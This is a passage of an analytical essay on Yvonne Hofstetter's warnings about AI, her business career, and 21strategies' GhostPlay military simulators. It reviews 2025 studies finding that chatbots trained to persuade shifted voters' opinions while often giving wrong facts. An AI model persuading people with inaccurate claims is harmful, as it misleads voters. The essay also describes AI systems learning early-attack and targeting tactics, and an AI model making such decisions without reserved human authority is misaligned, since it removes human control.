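In 2016 Hofstetter could not point to chatbots that answer a voter's objections one by one. By 2025 researchers could test such software, and its effects were clearly larger than those of most campaign material.

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. The version that combined the most effective techniques shifted opinions by about 16 points. At least a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

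The chatbots were persuasive mainly because they had extra training to persuade and were told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Information about the individual made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive on average. The facts they gave were often wrong, and the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Nature*, reports tests of chatbots on voters before real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025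 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

One experiment did find personal data useful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than against a human. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to rule out chance. The British experiments deserve more weight on this point because they were far larger, but they don't settle the question.

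About nine years after Hofstetter's book, these results support part of what she feared. They show that software can change political opinions by more than a trivial amount. But it does this mostly by arguing openly with people who know they are talking to a machine, while she described hidden manipulation based on a profile. Better control over personal data, one of her remedies, would therefore do little to weaken a chatbot that needs barely any such data. Her concern about who controls the software fits the new evidence better, since whoever trains and instructs the model decides which side it argues for.

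The experiments also leave out most of an election. The participants had agreed to take part, and outside a study few people discuss politics with the other side's chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting people's attention and estimated 48 to 74 dollars per persuaded voter, compared with about 100 for conventional campaigning. Conventional campaigning was still much easier to expand. Persuading voters at that price is hardly remote control. Rival parties can also buy the same models, and some of their efforts would presumably cancel out.

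### Running a society

Besides winning arguments, Scott's machine would need a simulator that resembles a real country, and it would have to keep steering the country while parties, courts and voters reacted. No experiment comes near this, and the poor forecasts for the American families suggest that the simulator alone would be very hard to build. AI systems have become much more capable since 2016, but writing and reasoning well doesn't show that a system can govern people who disagree with it.

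Hofstetter also writes that scientists could already build assistants that give political advice "ideologiefrei, gerecht" (free of ideology, just). This is probably the least supported claim in the chapter. Advice on taxes or borders depends on what the adviser is trying to achieve, and somebody has to choose that goal. She seems to see the difficulty, because two pages later she asks whether optimisation is always humane.

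Hesse's argument supports Hofstetter's conclusion without assuming such a capable machine. He distinguishes weak AI, the view that computers only simulate intelligent behaviour, from strong AI, the view that they actually behave intelligently. He argues that it is a short step from accepting the strong view to letting machines make decisions, holding them responsible and treating them as independent subjects. He thinks this would bring great dangers but, following Wagner, sees the real threat as people giving themselves up rather than robots seizing power.

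In his scenario, somebody proclaims the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, without anyone having observed it. A small caste then speaks for the supposedly all-powerful machines. Elections may even continue, as in Iran, as long as the machines have the last word. This could happen even if the machines weren't good at anything, provided that enough people believed in them.

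Hofstetter had described a milder case in Munich. For ten years, she said, software had calculated for currency traders how many euros to buy and at what price. Traders who had worked with it never wanted to trade without it again, even if they knew the market very well. Hofstetter found this frightening, although she thought the software often made the better decision. She gave no numbers for the traders, and Hesse's caste of priests is a thought experiment. But people can hand over decisions to software that is merely convenient, and experiments on accuracy or persuasion don't measure how readily they do so.

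## Selling AI while warning against it

The currency software that Hofstetter found frightening belonged to her own line of business. She had worked in automated trading before she took over Teramark, and when she warned the Bavarian parliament about intelligent machines, she was also selling them. A critic could call this hypocrisy, suspect that the warnings advertise the products, or ask why Hofstetter, who wrote *Der unsichtbare Krieg*, now builds AI for armed forces. The tension is plain from her CV, but no named critic is known to have made any of these objections.

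### From supply chains to currency hedging

Hofstetter started in 1999 at a firm called iXEC, according to a CV on the European Forum Alpbach's website. In 2000 or 2001 (her biographies give different years) she became a product manager at the American company EXE Technologies, whose software helped international businesses run their supply chains. She left in 2004, worked briefly for Altrilog and then spent four years at VH Finance Technologies. Comma Press says that after EXE she ran the German branch of an Irish firm that specialised in algorithmic currency trading, which uses software to determine what to buy and when.

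Teramark came out of the financial crisis through a management buyout in 2009. On its web page, Teramark Technologies offered industrial clients tools for risk management, logistics and, more vaguely, "information challenges". According to a profile of Hofstetter by the Swiss foundation GESDA, the software monitored financial markets and assessed their risks. The biography printed with her 2014 lecture says Teramark also built AI for unnamed state bodies.

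She left Teramark in 2019 and co-founded 21strategies a year later. One of its first products, Hedge21, is meant to protect exporters against changes in exchange rates. Suppose a German manufacturer sells a machine for a million dollars, payable in six months. If the dollar falls by 5 per cent against the euro in the meantime, the manufacturer gets 5 per cent fewer euros. It can hedge against that loss with a second transaction that gains when the dollar falls. Companies had already automated much of this process, but people often still decided when to hedge and how much. Hedge21 was supposed to automate that decision, according to Munich Startup's *Million-dollar investment for 21strategies*. An investment arm of Commerzbank and a firm from the United Arab Emirates put a seven-figure sum into 21strategies.

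The company now serves both the finance departments of large corporations and defence and security customers, according to Built In's *21strategies GmbH*. An undated biography, Rise of AI's *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter*, lists her as chief executive since 2020 and as Germany's representative on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board since 2023. The defence press referred to her as chief executive in September 2023. No later dated confirmation has come to light, nor has any report that she has left.

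### Does she do what she condemns?

In 2016 Hofstetter told Rabe that she did not want to be taken for an enemy of technology, because her main job was analysing large amounts of data for state clients and industry. That fits DW's description of her as a self-declared AI "evangelist", the software industry's term for someone who promotes a technology. Rabe found her reluctance to label herself understandable. He wrote that in the German debate the faintest doubt made a person an enemy of the future, while a touch of optimism made them a slave of Silicon Valley.

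This reply is not enough to answer the charge of hypocrisy. It confirms that she analyses data for a living, which is the basis of the charge. She would also need to show that her kind of analysis differs from the kind she condemns.

She came close to doing so in the discussion at the 2014 lecture. Young German engineers were moving to the United States, she said, partly because their business ideas broke European law. She told them to be more creative. The same methods could process data from production lines and logistics, a field that Germans call Industrie 4.0. Analysing a production line does not invade anyone's privacy.

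Most of what is known about her products fits this distinction. EXE dealt with goods. Hedge21 combines interest rates, inflation, economic growth and geopolitical events with the customer's own hedging rules, and does not need data from people's Facebook pages.

The state clients fit less well. The only one she described in detail was the Bavarian criminal police, and the system her team built for them analysed people. It recorded, for example, who had been in prison with whom, and found that the drug trade was moving from one ethnic group to another rather than from city to city. She presented the system as the work of "our company, my team", though it predated Teramark by about ten years. She did not tell her audience who Teramark's later state clients were, or whether their data concerned people.

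Hofstetter concluded from her police work that the state had so far taken data protection fairly seriously, while private firms doing the same analysis kept everything. This is a better defence than the one about production lines, because she can consistently analyse people's records under a law that forces her to delete them and criticise companies that accept no such limit. But readers have only her word for how her own clients behaved.

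Her work in trading is more awkward for her, because she told the parliament that high-frequency traders' profits come out of everyone's pensions after spending years in automated trading herself. But automated trading is not necessarily high-frequency trading. High-frequency traders exploit tiny price differences between exchanges, while a company that hedges wants to avoid a loss. Nothing in her published record shows that her Irish employer did high-frequency trading.

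Hedge21 is harder to separate from her warnings. In 2014 she worried about currency traders who no longer wanted to trade without their software. Six years later she co-founded a company to take over much the same decision. P+P Pöllath + Partners, the law firm that advised on its financing, explains in *pp advises fintech startup 21strategies seed financing round* that people had until then made this decision by hand, relying mostly on long professional experience. By the firm's account, the software recommends a reasonable adjustment to the treasurer, so the treasurer can still refuse, as the currency traders presumably could too.

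Even so, this is far from *Entmündigung*, because a corporation that buys Hedge21 has chosen it and can cancel the contract, whereas the loan applicants in her lecture never agreed to have their typing analysed. As far as anyone can tell from the products she has described, her warnings about citizens are not hypocritical. The charge has some force against her worry about professionals who stop deciding for themselves.

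### Warnings as advertising

Companies that sell clever software benefit when people believe software is clever. Teramark did little to separate its business from Hofstetter's warnings. Its company page, which included vacancies and contact details, was on a website named after her book *Sie wissen alles* ("They know everything"). Her profile there described both her duties as managing director and a mission to bring "the idea of a civilized human machine relationship" into society.

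Hofstetter also did some selling in the lecture. She told the politicians that professors of AI kept asking whether Teramark could take on their graduates, because it was the only German high-technology company they knew. She complained that the Bundestag was discussing 100 million for IT security over five years when Google spent 8 billion a year on research and development. One of her ideas for protecting citizens with technology was to put a layer of "multi-agent" software, made up of many small programs that coordinate with each other, around each person to check which data left and where they went. This was her own speciality. According to a biography for the 2019 Pirate Security Conference, she had worked since 1999 for companies that built multi-agent systems for the arms industry and for automated trading.

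Whether any of this brought in business is less clear. People who buy a book about smartphones and freedom aren't looking for financial risk software, and she told the parliament that Teramark had demand from abroad but none from Germany. She also predicted that the secure European infrastructure she wanted would need permanent subsidies. Those subsidies could have suited a supplier, but predicting them is an odd way to pitch an investment.

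The rules Hofstetter called for would mainly have restricted companies that make their money from personal data. If Teramark worked mostly for industry, the rules would have cost it little, so she wasn't making a sacrifice by asking for them. She disclosed her position in the printed lecture, which gives her job title under her name on the title page. She did have a business interest, but nobody has shown that it shaped what she wrote.

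### GhostPlay

21strategies began its military work with a simulator. In November 2021 the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt announced the project in *GhostPlay*, together with Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. Its purpose was to find out how far AI could speed up military decisions. One task, according to Mönch's *Three-year ‘GhostPlay’ Project to Examine Automated Decision-Making*, was to support a swarm of uncrewed systems in suppressing enemy air defences. The partners also promised to study the ethical side. GhostPlay was one of the projects funded by a 500-million-euro pandemic subsidy package for defence research.

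Hofstetter explained the simulator to Sprenger (2023) in *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch*. Programmers first copy a real place. A copy of Lithuania would be accurate "down to the last leaf", using satellite photographs and local authorities' databases. The programmers then add enemy weapons, modelled from public sources. Old East German army handbooks proved useful for understanding Russian tactics in Ukraine. "There is enough info ... kind of scary, really", she said. Algorithms play the opposing forces and improve over many simulated battles.

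In one set of trials, the researchers trained a simulated Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun on tank tracks. It learned to fire first at helicopters and missile-carrying drones, and later at loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before diving at a target. When a drone swarm appeared on its radar as a single cloud, it shot into the cloud until it could track the drones one by one. These results were preliminary and came from the project's own paper, with no outside test.

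On 5 November 2026, 21strategies presented the naval version, GhostPlay@SEA, in Berlin. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) lists the university, TKMS Atlas Elektronik, Hensoldt, Rheinmetall and a consultancy as its partners. According to Rozouvan's *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project*, Atlas leads and contributes uncrewed systems, Hensoldt models the sensors, a NATO centre for operations in shallow waters supplies scenarios, and 21strategies writes the decision-making software.

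The most critical report on the event is *First test*, by the journalist Matthias Monroy (2026). It describes more than 5,000 simulation runs that combined crewed ships with uncrewed boats and drones. The AI learned to destroy armed speedboats first and stopped using weapons that had proved ineffective. A purely defensive posture often failed, while an early, coordinated attack on the threats greatly improved the results. The partners also mentioned a first test off the Danish coast, but it is unclear what they tested.

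Monroy takes the result about early attack to mean that aggression is advantageous. This is a little unfair, because the simulated force was already under attack. But striking early is a risky lesson to apply in practice, because a real commander must first work out whether the approaching boats are hostile, and Hofstetter writes in her 2019 book that the line between war and peace has blurred.

### Is the defence work a change of heart?

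Building defence technology is consistent with the 2019 book, which ends with the question of how technology could help Europe defend itself.

In her 2014 lecture, Hofstetter asked her audience to remember three steps and said that things become critical at the last, when a machine works out whether to shoot down a jet. She closed with the wish "dass wir bestimmen, wie es hier weitergeht – und nicht Maschinen" (that we decide how things go on here, and not machines). Her company, 21strategies, now works on that last step. HENSOLDT (2023) praises it for training AI to make optimal decisions "at machine speed". Hofstetter told Sprenger that GhostPlay's "third-wave" AI makes surprising, more human-like decisions, whereas the older "second wave" only helps people to decide better or faster.

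She could answer that a simulator does not fire on anyone. *21 Strategies Defence Metaverse =Tactics 21 +CORES-X +JATOC*, a sales listing that an outside adviser posted on b2match in April 2026, promises that commanders can compare their options "without replacing human authority". Yet by 2023 the researchers were already considering whether to move some of the decision software into existing weapons, and Monroy writes that the virtual environment could be used to conduct operations as well as rehearse them. In Berlin the partners did not explain which decisions the AI should make alone and which they would reserve for people. Until they do, a reader of the 2014 lecture has good reason to object.

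Her own reasons for the defence work are hard to find. The nearest thing is her statement in the press release Hensoldt issued in 2023, when it bought a minority stake in 21strategies. She said her team had worked for military research laboratories and had then used its AI for currency and commodity hedging, which she called "more than ever a national security and preparedness issue". She said the team was now making the technology available for defence "once again".

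The record supports "once again". Christian Brandlhuber, Teramark's co-founder and head of technology, was still involved in defence projects while he worked there. He is now technology chief at 21strategies and co-wrote *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success Needs Tactics"), a paper on GhostPlay, with Borchert and Schaal. So Hofstetter didn't turn to the arms industry only after writing about war. Hensoldt announced GhostPlay three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion can't explain why the project started.

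In the same statement, Hofstetter said it mattered greatly to her that the AI should meet clients' requirements for legal and ethical compliance. She mentioned "value-based engineering", a method for building ethical values into a system from the design stage. This is close to her 2014 request that engineers design data protection into devices. But in her lecture she called on politicians to make the rules, while in the press release she refers to what the client requires. Military clients are also bound by law, and a press release is not where readers would expect her to examine her own position. Still, no interview has come to light in which she explains how GhostPlay fits with her wish that people, and not machines, should decide.

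### What her inside knowledge is worth

Ursula Münch, who chaired the 2014 event, introduced Hofstetter as someone who worked with this technology every day and therefore knew what it could do. The same job gave Hofstetter both that experience and a commercial interest in AI.

Hofstetter's commercial interest in AI doesn't make her claims false. The American team's count of flash crashes, for example, is right or wrong regardless of what she sells. Her interest matters when readers have only her word, as with her stories about her colleague's insurance surcharge and the currency traders. These would deserve caution even from a disinterested author, because nobody can check them.

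Her experience also covers less than Münch's introduction suggests. Teramark's page describes her as the link between customers and the technology department, while Brandlhuber developed the algorithms. That role makes her well placed to know what clients ask for, but none of her published biographies mentions a job at a consumer credit agency, a health insurer or a social network, the businesses behind her most alarming examples. When she told the parliament that all data are credit data, she was citing that week's *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and the founder of ZestFinance rather than her own experience.

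The police system is the best reason to listen to her. Few outsiders would have guessed that deleting a computer's conclusions could cost more than drawing them. She gave no figures, but she named the client and said roughly when the work was done, so any member of the parliament she was addressing could have asked the police whether her account was true.
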